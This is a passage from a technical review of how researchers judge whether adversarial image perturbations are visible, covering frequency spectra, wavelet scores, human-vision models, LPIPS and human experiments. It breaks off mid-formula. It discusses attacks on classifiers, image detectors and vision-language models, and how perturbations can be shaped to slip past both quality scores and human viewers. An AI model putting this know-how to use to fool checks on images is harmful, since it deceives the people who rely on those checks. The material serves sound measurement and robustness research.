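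Converting the difference from pixels to frequencies does not preserve the other norms. The stripes have an ∞-norm of 8 in pixels, but all their energy is at a single frequency, while random grain with the same 2-norm spreads its energy over thousands of frequencies. A limit on each pixel therefore does not limit each frequency evenly. A spectrum adds to a norm by showing how the energy is distributed across frequencies.

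### What a magnitude spectrum leaves out

The full transform loses no information, but a plot of its magnitudes omits the phases, which record where the waves line up. Moving a pattern by some number of pixels multiplies every F(u, v) by a number of magnitude 1, which changes the phases but not the magnitudes. So a faint patch on a person's cheek has the same magnitude spectrum as the same patch on the wall behind them.

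The magnitude spectrum discards more than position. Changing one pixel by 200 steps produces a perfectly flat magnitude spectrum, with a value of 200 at every frequency. Changing 40,000 randomly chosen pixels in a 256 × 256 image by one step each, up or down at random, produces a spectrum that fluctuates around the same level. Both perturbations have a 2-norm of 200, and their spectra become almost indistinguishable when averaged over many images. However, most people would notice a pixel-sized dot 200 steps too bright on a smooth background, while very few would notice scattered changes of one step.

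Jiang and colleagues tested what the transform's magnitudes and phases each contribute by training a network to reproduce pictures of faces. With magnitudes alone, the network kept the outlines of the faces but got the colours completely wrong, and with phases alone it failed to reconstruct the faces. Dropping either one reduced the PSNR from 21.7 dB to below 16 dB.

A test on image classifiers supports the same conclusion. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on images with random noise whose typical strength at each frequency matched that of artificial fog. Accuracy on the densest fog fell from 74% to 46%, whereas it should have risen if the magnitudes captured what matters about fog. This result concerns models, not viewers, and Yin and colleagues suggest that coarse information is harder for a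 model to learn to ignore. Still, two changes with matching average magnitudes had very different effects.

### The spectrum of the difference and the difference of two spectra

Papers show two kinds of frequency plot for a perturbation, often under similar names. To get the spectrum of the difference, |F(δ)|, researchers subtract the images and then transform the result. To get the difference of two spectra, |F(x + δ)| − |F(x)|, they transform both images, drop the phases and then subtract the magnitudes.

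The spectrum of the difference between two images can differ greatly from the difference between their magnitude spectra. Suppose a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, with the column that falls off one side reappearing on the other. The shift changes pixels along edges in the picture, so the spectrum of the difference is far from zero. But the shift leaves the magnitude at every frequency unchanged, so the difference between the magnitude spectra is exactly zero.

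Smaller discrepancies occur at each frequency of an ordinary perturbation. Suppose that the original has a wave of strength 100 and the perturbation adds a wave of strength 20 at the same frequency:

| Position of the added wave | Spectrum of the difference | Difference of two spectra |
|---|---|---|
| Crests on the original's crests | 20 | +20 |
| A quarter of a cycle away | 20 | about +2 |
| Crests on the original's troughs | 20 | −20 |

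The difference of two spectra is never larger in size than the spectrum of the difference, but it can be much smaller. A nearly blank plot of the difference of spectra is therefore weak evidence that little has changed. However, someone without the original can still compare the image's spectrum with that of typical photographs, even though they cannot compute a difference image.

In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) use the difference of two spectra to study Glaze and Nightshade. Artists run these tools on their work before posting it online, so that image generators trained on it learn the wrong thing. The researchers average the three colour channels into a grey image, compute log(1 + |F|) for the clean and altered versions, where F is the Fourier transform, and subtract one from the other. They also average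 each spectrum over rings around its centre, which gives a curve from coarse to fine detail. The perturbations changed energy mainly along the directions in which the artwork's spectrum was already strong, unlike evenly spread noise. The grey conversion limits this finding, because it removes any change that raises red and lowers blue by the same amount.

The plot uses a logarithm because in most photographs the coarsest waves are thousands of times stronger than the finest, and on an ordinary scale it would be a white dot on black. But subtracting logarithms compares ratios. If a perturbation adds 100 to two magnitudes, raising one from 10,000 to 10,100 and the other from 10 to 110, the change on the log scale is about 0.01 for the first and 2.3 for the second. Because photographs have so little high-frequency content, even noise spread evenly over all frequencies will look like a high-frequency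 disturbance in such a plot.

This may explain part of a disagreement in the literature. In *MANI-Pure*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) plot the magnitudes of clean and adversarial images beside the spectra of the perturbations themselves, and conclude that adversarial perturbations are concentrated at high frequencies. Yin and colleagues plotted the spectrum of the difference and found that perturbations against an ordinary classifier were spread about evenly across frequencies. They too called these perturbations "high-frequency", but explicitly in comparison with photographs. Perturbations against a classifier trained to withstand attacks were skewed towards low frequencies. The two papers also use different attacks and models, and Yin and colleagues warn that such statistics always depend on how the attacker builds the perturbation.

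Most published spectra are averages over many images, which smooth out the peculiarities of single images and bring out what the perturbations have in common. Yin and colleagues took the magnitudes first and then averaged them. Averaging the perturbations first would instead let random ones cancel, leaving only a pattern common to all the images. Either way, an average can hide a rare case. If one image in a hundred has a peak 50 times the usual strength, the average at that frequency rises by only about half, although the peak would be obvious in a plot of that image alone. Display choices can also distort a spectrum. For their larger photographs, Zeng and colleagues clipped the values to a fixed range and rescaled them to make the heatmaps easier to read, so brightness in those heatmaps is not proportional to strength.

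### Scores based on frequency

The simplest score is the share of a perturbation's energy above some frequency. Yin and colleagues define it as ‖H(δ)‖² / ‖δ‖², where H is a filter that keeps only high frequencies and ‖·‖ is the 2-norm. The score depends heavily on the filter. For 32 × 32 images, theirs keeps a block of 27 × 27 entries around the frequency that is highest in both directions. This block contains 71% of all entries, so plain random noise scores about 0.71. A fine chessboard scores 1, but one-pixel-wide vertical stripes score 0 because they do not vary from top to bottom and so fall outside the block, even though their horizontal frequency is as high as possible.

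The score that has spread furthest in research on adversarial examples comes from Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*. They apply one Haar split, discard the three detail parts and rebuild the image from the coarse part alone. Call the result φ(x). With the Haar wavelet, this simply replaces every 2 × 2 block by its average. The low-frequency distortion over a set of n images is then

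LF = (1/n) · Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(xᵢ + δᵢ)‖₂

Because φ is linear, the score depends only on the perturbation. The halves have an LF of 2,048, equal to their full 2-norm, and the stripes have an LF of 0.

On ImageNet photographs, Luo and colleagues compared their attack with the older one by Carlini and Wagner:

| Attack | 2-norm | LF |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.51 | 0.67 |
| Luo and colleagues, without the low-frequency limit | 2.34 | 1.05 |
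| Luo and colleagues, with the limit | 1.81 | 0.06 |

The older attack makes the smaller change by the 2-norm, but the new one has an LF eleven times smaller, so the two measures rank the attacks in opposite orders. However, the new attack minimises a close variant of LF that uses absolute instead of squared differences, so its low score confirms that the minimisation worked and is not independent evidence that people see less. The effect was also much weaker on the small CIFAR-100 images, where the limit reduced LF only from 0.17 to 0.13. The units are uncertain too, because the paper lists a 2-norm of about 55 for another attack with a budget of 8/255, when the largest possible value for a 224 × 224 image is about 12 on the 0-to-1 scale. Comparing the rows with each other is therefore safer than comparing the numbers with those in other papers.

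Another weakness of a single Haar split is that its result depends on how a pattern lines up with the blocks. Suppose the difference consists of vertical stripes two pixels wide, alternating between +8 and −8. If each stripe coincides with a column of blocks, every block average is 8 or −8 and LF is 2,048. Shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel would look practically the same to viewers, but every block would then contain as much +8 as −8, so LF would drop to 0.

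LF is still used. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality scores, including LF, because individual scores can disagree about adversarial images and an attacker can optimise against any of them.

Focal frequency loss, also from Jiang and colleagues, began as a way to train networks that generate images. It multiplies the squared difference at each frequency by a weight:

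FFL = (1/MN) · Σ w(u, v) · |F₁(u, v) − F₂(u, v)|²

The paper first divides each F by √(MN). The weight w is the size of the difference at that frequency divided by the largest such difference, so it runs from 0 to 1. Without the weight, the formula would be the mean squared error. When Jiang and colleagues removed the weight, their results were close to those of ordinary training on pixels.

With the weight, the stripes score 64 and the halves about 55. The halves score lower because their energy is spread over several frequencies, and the weaker ones count for less. A single smooth wave across the whole picture, with the same 2-norm, also scores 64. Focal frequency loss therefore measures how concentrated a difference is in frequency, not whether it is coarse or fine. This suits training a generator, where the training should focus on the frequencies the generator currently gets most wrong,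 but it makes the loss a poor measure of visibility.

Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda proposed a different kind of comparison in December 2025. Their frequency cosine similarity, as Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) describes it, measures how well the shape of the noise's spectrum matches that of the original image. A cosine similarity between two lists of numbers A and B is

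(A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where A · B is the sum of the products of matching entries. It equals 1 when the lists are proportional, whatever their size. Making a perturbation ten times stronger thus leaves the score unchanged, so it can only complement a measure of strength. The reasoning behind it is that noise shaped like the image blends into its textures, whereas noise of the usual kind looks like grain laid over the top. Yoshida and Okuda built an attack around this idea and tested it on house numbers, everyday objects and textures such as terrain and fabric. According to Doshisha University, the altered images were closer to the originals in structure and texture than those from existing methods.

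This idea conflicts with the one behind LF. Photographs are strongest at coarse frequencies, so a perturbation with a matching spectrum must be mostly coarse as well, and LF penalises coarse perturbations. The halves would match a typical photograph's spectrum far better than the stripes would, yet they receive the worst possible LF for their 2-norm. LF assumes that people overlook fine changes, while a score based on matching spectra assumes that they overlook changes resembling what is already in the picture. The mathematics of the transforms does not show which assumption is correct.

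### Images that look alike and spectra that do not

Kalmykov and colleagues give one of the clearest recent demonstrations that a wavelet plot can show changes that are not visible in a printed picture. They attacked neural image compression, in which one network shrinks a picture to a small file and another rebuilds it. The altered picture is meant to look normal, but the rebuilt one is damaged. Using three compression models and about 150 photographs, they compared a standard attack on pixels with a new attack that alters wavelet coefficients, mostly the weak ones.

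In their figures, the original and altered pictures look alike at normal size and differ slightly in the enlarged details. The wavelet coefficients differ visibly after the standard attack, which leaves noise throughout the fine detail, including in flat background areas where the original has almost none. After the new attack, the coefficients closely resemble the original's.

Most of that contrast probably comes from the strength of the perturbations, not their arrangement. For the model in the main figure, the average PSNR was 34.4 dB with the standard attack and 54.3 dB with the new one, which correspond to typical changes of about 4.9 and 0.5 brightness steps. By Parseval's theorem, a perturbation with a hundredth of the energy in pixels also has a hundredth of the energy in wavelets, so its wavelet coefficients would look cleaner whichever frequencies it changed.

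It is also uncertain whether the standard attack was invisible. Kalmykov and colleagues judge from the figure that all its altered pictures are visually imperceptible. But for another of the three models, they report the neural-network distance LPIPS and take 0.01 as the threshold of visibility. The new attack averaged 0.0028 and the standard attack 0.545, more than fifty times the threshold. A fairer comparison would give both perturbations the same 2-norm, so that their wavelet coefficients had equal total energy. Any remaining contrast between the plots would then come from how each attack distributed that energy.

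## The case for models of human vision

Psychologists have measured for decades how faint a pattern can be before people miss it, and how well texture hides it. A model of human vision uses these measurements to estimate whether a typical person would see the difference between an original image and an altered one, given the brightness of the screen and the viewing distance. Unlike a norm or a spectrum, it accounts for what people can see, and a computer can run it on thousands of images.

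### The faintest visible stripes

The basic measurement uses a grating, a set of stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly around an average. Its contrast is

contrast = (brightest − darkest) / (2 × average)

which is 0 for an even grey and 1 for stripes that go all the way to black. The threshold is the lowest contrast an observer can detect, and contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold, so a threshold of 0.5% means a sensitivity of 200. The contrast sensitivity function gives this sensitivity at each spatial frequency. Researchers state the frequency in cycles per degree of the visual field, where one degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.

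Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, switched a grating on and off on an evenly lit screen while the observer adjusted the contrast until the stripes were barely visible. Sensitivity was highest at 4 cycles per degree and fell for both coarser and finer stripes. On a screen ten thousand times dimmer, sensitivity was lower and the sensitivity curve shifted towards coarser stripes. The only subjects were the two researchers, but later studies with more people have found the same general shape.

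Fine stripes are hard to see mainly because the eye's optics blur them, and very coarse ones because neighbouring nerve cells inhibit each other, which weakens the response to gradual changes. Coarse stripes are much easier to see when they flicker, which may be one reason why alternating two images is such a demanding test.

Most experiments vary only two or three conditions. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) fits one model to 18 sets of measurements. In dim light, sensitivity grows with the square root of the light reaching the eye. It then levels off, and for patterns without colour it starts to fall above about 1,000 candelas per square metre, far brighter than an ordinary monitor. Larger patterns are easier to see, up to a size limit that is smaller for fine patterns. Sensitivity also falls with distance from the point where the observer is looking, most steeply for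 fine patterns.

Colour changes the shape of the curve. People see coarse red-green and yellow-violet patterns without the loss that affects coarse grey ones, but their sensitivity to fine colour patterns is poor. The model therefore computes one sensitivity S for brightness and one for each of the two colour directions, multiplies each by the matching contrast C, and adds the squares:

E = (S₁C₁)² + (S₂C₂)² + (S₃C₃)²

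The model predicts that people detect the pattern when E reaches 1. If the brightness and red-green parts of a pattern are each at 80% of their thresholds, E = 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, so people should see the pattern even though neither part would be visible alone.

The model's typical error is 3.59 decibels, or a factor of about 1.5 in contrast. Observers usually differ from each other by 3.0 to 3.9 decibels, so a model of the average person could hardly do much better. Ashraf and colleagues also fitted a general-purpose neural network to the same data. Its error was 5.8 decibels, and it predicted implausible trends where there were few measurements.

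Readers cannot easily check their own contrast sensitivity function. The Campbell-Robson chart, popular in textbooks, shows stripes that become finer from left to right and change in contrast from bottom to top. In *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart Is Not the Contrast Sensitivity Function*, Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021) tested 170 people and found that the edge where the stripes vanish does not trace the viewer's function, although it is supposed to.

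### Pixels, distance and zoom

An image file has no cycles per degree until someone displays it. The conversion needs the number of pixels in one degree of the viewer's visual field, which is approximately

pixels per degree = 0.01745 × distance in cm × pixels per cm

*Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Deng and Karam, 2020) assumes a viewing distance of 60 cm and a screen with 31.5 pixels per cm, which gives about 33 pixels per degree. Sharper screens and longer viewing distances give more pixels per degree, and 60 is a convenient round figure.

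One cycle of one-pixel stripes is two pixels wide, one light and one dark. At 60 pixels per degree, the stripes have 30 cycles per degree, close to the limit of what most people can see. The table also includes a wave that repeats 15 times across a 256-pixel image.

| Viewing | Image pixels per degree | One-pixel stripes | 15 waves across 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original distance | 60 | 30 cycles per degree | 3.5 cycles per degree |
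| Half the distance | 30 | 15 | 1.8 |
| Original distance, enlarged four times | 15 | 7.5 | 0.9 |

At the original distance, the wave that repeats 15 times is almost exactly at the peak of human sensitivity. Moving closer or zooming in takes it away from that peak and brings the fine stripes towards it. A perturbation that a person cannot see at arm's length may therefore be obvious to them after zooming in. For the same reason, a perturbation that an image-processing paper calls "low-frequency" is not necessarily visible or invisible.

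A perturbation with sharp edges mixes coarse and fine waves, so it can be easier to see than its main wave alone. In the earlier example with one lighter and one darker half, the main wave has 0.23 cycles per degree at 60 pixels per degree, and a smooth wave that coarse is relatively hard to see. But Campbell and Robson found that, below about 0.8 cycles per degree, sharp-edged stripes were much easier to see than smooth ones. Some of the finer waves in the edge are near the frequency people see best.

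### Texture hides what a clear sky shows

Contrast sensitivity functions come from experiments on plain backgrounds, but photographs are rarely plain. A faint pattern is harder to see where the picture already contains a stronger one, especially one of similar fineness and direction. This effect is called masking. Because of it, the same grain can be visible in the sky and invisible in the grass.

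Predicting whether a perturbation is visible requires knowing both where it is and which frequencies it contains. A magnitude spectrum leaves out position, and frequency can't be measured from a single pixel. Vision models therefore use local frequency channels, which are filters that each respond to a limited range of frequencies and orientations in one small area of the image.

Evidence also suggests that the visual system works in roughly this way. A grating with sharp edges is the sum of a smooth wave with the same spacing, a second wave three times finer and one third as strong, and further, weaker waves. Campbell and Robson alternated sharp-edged and smooth gratings and raised the contrast until the observer could tell them apart. The observer could do so just when the second wave reached the contrast at which it would be visible on its own. At 8 cycles per degree, this required about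 40 times the contrast needed to see any stripes at all. They concluded that the nervous system contains separate mechanisms for different ranges of frequency.

Masking and contrast sensitivity are also easy to combine in one model. Masking looks different at different frequencies and brightness levels, but according to Ashraf and colleagues, the differences largely disappear when each contrast is divided by its own threshold. A model can thus start with the contrast sensitivity function and apply the same masking rule at all frequencies and brightness levels.

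### A visible-difference predictor, step by step

The best-known early model of this kind is the Visible Differences Predictor, which Daly published in 1993. It works in six steps:

1. The program converts pixel values into light, using the properties of the screen, and then compresses the result because the eye responds to relative changes. On a typical screen, stripes of ±8 around mid-grey have a contrast of about 14%.
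2. It weights each spatial frequency by the contrast sensitivity function for the stated viewing distance.
3. It splits both images into channels, each covering one band of frequencies and one range of directions, and keeps track of position.
4. At each position in each channel, it raises the threshold according to how much pattern the images already contain there.
5. It divides the difference between the images by the raised threshold and converts the result, d, into a probability of detection. A typical curve is P = 1 − e^(−d^3.5), which gives about 8% at half the threshold, 63% at the threshold and almost 100% at twice the threshold.
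6. It combines the channels at each position on the assumption that they detect independently. If three channels each have a 20% chance of detecting the change, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

The fourth step depends on a number called the masking slope. The HDR-VDP project, which distributes a version of Daly's model for comparison with its own model, sets the slope to 0.9 because that value best fit the results of masking experiments. With that slope, a texture ten times stronger than its own threshold raises the threshold for a similar pattern by a factor of about 10^0.9, or nearly 8.

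Li, Meyer and Klassen (1998) describe the output as a map of the probability of detection across the picture. For perturbations, this is more useful than a single score because it would clearly separate the 20 × 20 patch that barely changed SSIM from the unaltered area around it.

A later predictor, *HDR-VDP-3* (2023), covers both ordinary and very high-contrast images, and can predict visible differences, overall quality or distortions of contrast. Researchers who use it to support a claim that a perturbation is invisible need its prediction of visible differences, because an image can have a visible flaw and still be of good quality.

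Wolski and colleagues (2018) report that existing visibility predictors work well for simple patterns such as gratings but worse for complex images such as photographs, because they leave out higher-level effects of image content. A faint mark on a face, for example, may draw more attention than the same mark on a wall of similar texture. The predictions are therefore most reliable for plain areas such as sky, where noise is also easiest to see.

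### Thresholds for 8 × 8 blocks

Simpler models developed from JPEG compression, which divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns. A block-based just-noticeable-difference model sets a threshold for each pattern, which is the largest change in the pattern's strength that people are expected not to notice.

Deng and Karam use a formula by Albert Ahumada and colleagues for the smallest visible change in light, T:

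log₁₀ T = log₁₀[T₀ / (0.7 + 0.3 cos²θ)] + K(log₁₀ f − log₁₀ f₀)²

Here f is the pattern's frequency in cycles per degree and θ describes its direction. On their screen, with a mid-grey background, f₀ is about 5.4 cycles per degree, T₀ is about 0.93 candelas per square metre and K is about 2.9. The squared term makes the threshold rise on both sides of f₀, in line with the shape of the contrast sensitivity function. θ is 0° for stripes along the rows or columns and 90° for exact diagonals. The threshold for exact diagonals is a further 43% higher because people see diagonal patterns less well.

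The thresholds apply to the strengths of the cosine patterns, but it is easy to work out the pixel changes they allow:

| Pattern in the block | Cycles per degree | Largest pixel change at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes near the peak of sensitivity | 6.2 | about 0.7 steps |
| Finest stripes | 14.4 | about 2.2 steps |
| Finest diagonal pattern | 20.4 | about 8.3 steps |

According to this model, the finest diagonal pattern can be twelve times as strong as the stripes in the first row before anyone notices it. The first row also suggests that a regular pattern of one brightness step could be visible on a plain background.

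Andrew Watson's widely used model from the early 1990s adds adjustments for the brightness of each block and for masking. If t is the threshold on a plain background and c is the strength of the same pattern in the original block, the masked threshold is

m = the larger of t and |c|^0.7 × t^0.3

Suppose t is 10 and a perturbation changes the pattern's strength by 40. In a block of clear sky, where c is close to zero, m stays at 10 and the change is four times the threshold. In a block of grass where c is 200, m rises to about 81, and the same change is about half the threshold.

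These thresholds each apply to one pattern at a time. Deng and Karam doubled all 64 to allow a larger perturbation. If a perturbation reached every doubled threshold, the typical pixel change would be about 23 steps, which would be easy to see. A complete model therefore needs a rule for adding up many small changes, such as the sixth step of Daly's predictor.

### Perturbations shaped to fit human vision

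Researchers have used parts of these models to make perturbations less visible, and the results give some idea of how well each part works.

The simplest addition is a better measure of colour. CIEDE2000, an international standard formula, compares two colours by lightness, colourfulness and hue, and weights the differences to match how people judge colour samples. Engineers often treat a value of about 1 as just noticeable. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* notes that some attacks limit a perceptual colour distance instead of a norm. This makes sense because equal steps in red, green and blue do not look equally large. But the formula compares single colours and does not account for spatial frequency. Brightening a mid-grey wall by 8 steps gives a CIEDE2000 difference of about 3 at every pixel. Adding a fine chessboard pattern of ±8 gives about the same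 difference, even though the pattern may blur into an even grey at a normal viewing distance.

Just-noticeable-difference limits replace the single budget with a separate limit for each pixel or frequency. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, compute the limit for each pixel as

limit = M + A − 0.3 × (the smaller of M and A)

M is masking by texture, estimated from edges and local contrast. A is adaptation to the brightness of the surroundings. In the usual version, A is 20 steps on black, falls to 3 on mid-grey and rises to 6 on white. The paper's version omits the added 3 for the darker half, so A drops to zero at mid-grey and then jumps. On a smooth mid-grey wall, M is about zero, so the limit is 3 steps. In texture where M is 15, the limit is about 17. By this estimate, the common budget of 16 is roughly right for strong texture but five times too high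 for the wall.

However, attackers often loosen these limits. Wang and colleagues multiply theirs by a factor of 1 or more because they observed informally that exceeding them occasionally does little harm. In *AdvJND*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020) go further. They square the limits, which exaggerates the contrast between textured and smooth areas, and then rescale them so that the largest equals the original budget, because changes of the original size would rarely fool the model. The rescaled limits still direct the noise into textured areas, but they no longer show whether anyone would notice it. In the paper's enlarged examples, which include a patch of sky, smooth areas look cleaner than with the standard attack.

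Deng and Karam limited their perturbation in the frequency domain. When it used all frequencies, it looked about as visible as an ordinary perturbation with a budget of 10. Low frequencies alone mostly caused discoloured areas, while middle and high frequencies produced patterns they call nearly imperceptible. They judged visibility by eye. Their perturbation is the same for every photograph, so it cannot be adapted to the texture of any particular one.

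Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, tested masking on 35 people. They modified a standard attack so that it changed only pixels in complex surroundings. They measured complexity by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of nearby pixels at each level of grey. Entropy is zero in an even grey patch and high in one with many different greys.

The researchers altered 80 photographs with the standard attack and again with the modified one. Each participant saw 240 pairs in random order. Every original appeared once with an identical copy, once with the standard version and once with the version with hidden noise. Each pair stayed on the screen for five seconds, and the participant then chose "Identical" or "Different".

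On average, participants called the standard versions identical less than half the time and the hidden ones more than half the time. The difference was more than twice the typical spread (an effect size of about 2.29), which is very large for a study of this kind. Weaker noise is unlikely to explain the difference, because both attacks had to make the model at least 99% confident in the wrong label, and an attack that spares part of the image generally has to change the rest more. The result is good evidence that moving noise into texture makes it harder to see.

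Göpfert and colleagues conclude that people did not perceive the versions with hidden noise as different from the originals, but one of their statistical tests contradicts this. Participants called these versions identical to the originals significantly less often than they did pairs that really were identical. The paper's appendix also mentions remaining artifacts around strong edges. Entropy is a crude measure of how well a region masks noise because it ignores how the greys are arranged. A smooth gradient can contain the same mix of greys as a patch of grass but would hide much less noise.

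### LPIPS and what neural networks see

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images using a neural network trained to recognise objects, rather than a theory of vision. The network processes both images, and at several layers the program records the features, which are numbers that describe each area of the image. At each layer, the program scales the features to a common length, subtracts one image's features from the other's, squares and weights the differences, and averages them over the image. The score is the sum of these averages, so identical images score 0. The weights come from a large set of human judgements in which people saw an original patch and two altered versions, and chose the version that looked closer to the original.

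This approach is useful because its features respond to texture and shape, which people also notice, as well as to individual pixels. But it has no natural threshold of visibility. A paper may choose one, as Kalmykov and colleagues did with 0.01, but the network has no information about how large the image appears to the viewer.

Neural networks may also not see faint patterns as people do. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested eight openly available models that answer questions about images. They showed each model noise of a particular fineness at many contrast levels and asked whether the image contained a pattern. The correlation between each model's sensitivity curve and the human contrast sensitivity function ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, where 1 would mean the same shape. No model matched both the shape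 and the level of human sensitivity, and most were less sensitive than people to coarse patterns. Small changes to the question's wording also changed the results. Such models are therefore poor substitutes for human observers, at least for faint patterns.

### When the scores disagree

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer give a clear example in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (August 2026). They altered AI-generated pictures so that detection software would classify them as photographs, using two versions of an attack with a budget of 3/255.

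| Attack | SSIM (1 = identical) | LPIPS (0 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the network's internal description of the image | about 0.96 | about 0.24 |
| Aimed at the LPIPS difference between the image and its reconstruction | about 0.96 | about 0.38 |

The two attacks have the same SSIM score, but the second has a much worse LPIPS score. JPEG compression scored better on LPIPS than both attacks, although Demchenko and colleagues describe its artifacts as significant. They did not ask viewers to judge the images, so it is unclear which score is right.

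The LPIPS values are surprisingly high for such small perturbations. With a budget of 3, the PSNR cannot fall below 38.6 dB. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks* reports a standard attack with a budget of 16 that has at least ten times as much squared error, with a PSNR of 28.6 dB, but a better (lower) LPIPS of 0.155. The two studies used different pictures and perhaps different versions of LPIPS, which could account for part of the gap. But LPIPS is itself a neural network, so a perturbation designed to disturb a network's features can probably affect the score more than it affects what people see.

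The data used to develop these scores may be another cause. Larson and Chandler (2010), in *Most apparent distortion*, argue that people judge images differently depending on the strength of the damage. They search for a distortion that is barely visible, often comparing the image with the original point by point, but judge an obvious one by how badly it spoils the picture. Researchers have fitted most quality scores to judgements of obvious blur, noise or compression. A score can rank such images well and still be unreliable near the threshold of visibility, where claims of invisibility are made.

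A score's errors matter more when an attack is optimised to keep that score low, because the attack will favour changes whose visibility the score underestimates. If the score is computed from a greyscale version of the image, for example, the attack can change the colours without changing the grey values. A score that works well on ordinary distortions may therefore fail on a perturbation designed to keep it low. Models of human vision are more accurate than norms, but they still have errors that an attack can exploit.

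One reply is to report several scores at once. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks*, from October 2026, uses nine. Six compare the altered image with the original, two judge the altered image alone, and one compares whole collections of images. The results below are for three ordinary attacks with a budget of 16/255. MS-SSIM is a version of SSIM that works at several image sizes, NIQE measures how far an image departs from the statistics of natural photographs, and FID compares collections. Higher is better for MS-SSIM, and lower is better for the other three.

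| Attack | MS-SSIM | LPIPS | NIQE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.953 | 0.155 | 8.29 | 40.9 |
| MDCSMI | 0.903 | 0.343 | 23.74 | 73.3 |
| OPS | 0.879 | 0.293 | 6.75 | 143.2 |

Of the seven attacks in the study, OPS has the best NIQE score but the worst MS-SSIM and FID scores. If only NIQE were reported, OPS could appear to be the least noticeable attack. LPIPS and MS-SSIM also rank OPS and MDCSMI in opposite orders.

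The same study compares attacks at equal success rates, which allows a test of just-noticeable-difference limits. At a success rate of about 63%, an attack that uses such limits had an LPIPS of 0.320, while two attacks that reduce visibility by other means had 0.156 and 0.162. Either the limits did not work well in that attack or LPIPS did not capture their benefit, and no combination of scores can show which.

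Reporting several scores makes it harder to pick a flattering one, and it exposes attacks that improve one score at the expense of the others. If all nine improve, the altered images have probably become closer to the originals in most respects. But the scores overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent scores would be. None of the nine takes viewing distance as an input, and none has an established threshold for when people can see a change. The study lists the gap between its scores and human perception as a limitation, and names experiments with people as the natural next step.

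## The case for testing people

Norms, spectra and models of vision are used to predict whether people will see a perturbation, but the most direct way to find out is to show it to them. Even contrast sensitivity functions and LPIPS are based on earlier human judgements. A score is wrong if it disagrees with a well-run experiment on the same images under the same viewing conditions.

A poor experiment can still lead researchers to conclude that a visible perturbation is invisible. The result depends on what they ask, how many people they ask and how they treat wrong answers.

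### Four ways to ask

In a yes/no test, the participant sees one image and says whether someone has altered it. Altered and clean images appear in random order, without the originals for comparison. This test comes closest to the situation of a guard or curator, except that the participant knows to look for alterations. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), for example, participants judged 25 clean images and 25 that an attack on vision-language models had altered.

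In a same/different test, the participant sees two images and says whether they are identical. Some pairs contain an original and its altered copy. Others must contain the same image twice, because people sometimes report differences that do not exist. Göpfert and colleagues used this design to test whether people could see noise hidden in texture.

In a forced choice between two images, participants see the original and the altered copy in random positions and must pick the altered one, guessing if necessary. Someone who sees no difference will be right about half the time. Participants can't answer "neither", so their reluctance to call an image altered does not affect the result.

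An extra answer option can undo this advantage. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean images with copies containing an adversarial patch. They could answer that the left image, the right image, both or neither looked adversarial. They picked out the altered copy in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for another attack. But participants who faintly suspected one image could answer that both looked clean. A forced choice would have made them pick a side, and guessing alone would have scored 50%. The 4.2% is therefore good evidence that the patches look ordinary, but weaker evidence that nobody could tell the images apart. The obvious patches in the other pairs may also have led people to expect something more conspicuous.

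In the method of adjustment, participants turn up the strength of a perturbation until they can just see it, or turn it down until it disappears, and the researcher averages several settings. Campbell and Robson measured contrast thresholds this way, and researchers have since used the method to compare pixel norms. It is fast because every setting gives an estimate of the threshold. However, participants always know that a perturbation is present, and each decides what counts as "just visible".

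### Reading a threshold from a curve

The other three designs give a share of answers at each strength, and plotting these shares against strength gives a psychometric curve. It is usually S-shaped, flat where nobody sees the change, steep in the middle and flat again where everybody does. For a forced choice, a common formula is

P(correct) = g + (1 − g) · F(s)

where s is the strength of the perturbation, g is the share of correct answers from guessing alone, and F(s) is the share of trials on which people really see the change. The threshold is often the strength at which F is one half. This corresponds to 75% correct with two options and about 67% with three.

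*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports three points on such a curve. Participants judged face photographs in a three-choice task, with 30 pairs of original and altered photographs at each budget. The last column gives the formula's result with g set to the paper's chance rate of one third.

| Budget | Correct | Estimated share really seen |
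|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35.0% | 2.5% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% | 41% |
| 16/255 | 88.3% | 82% |

The curve crosses 67% correct between 8 and 16, and a straight line between those two points puts the threshold at about 9 or 10. Three points give only a rough curve, so a study measuring a threshold should test several budgets near it.

### Detection rates and false alarms

In the yes/no test of the attack on vision-language models, participants identified 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8. The paper concludes that 58% of the images with the larger budget pass a human check, even when people know to look for perturbations. But a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of unaltered images that people call altered. Someone who called every image altered would have a detection rate of 100% even if they couldn't see any of the perturbations.

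Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", takes both rates into account:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

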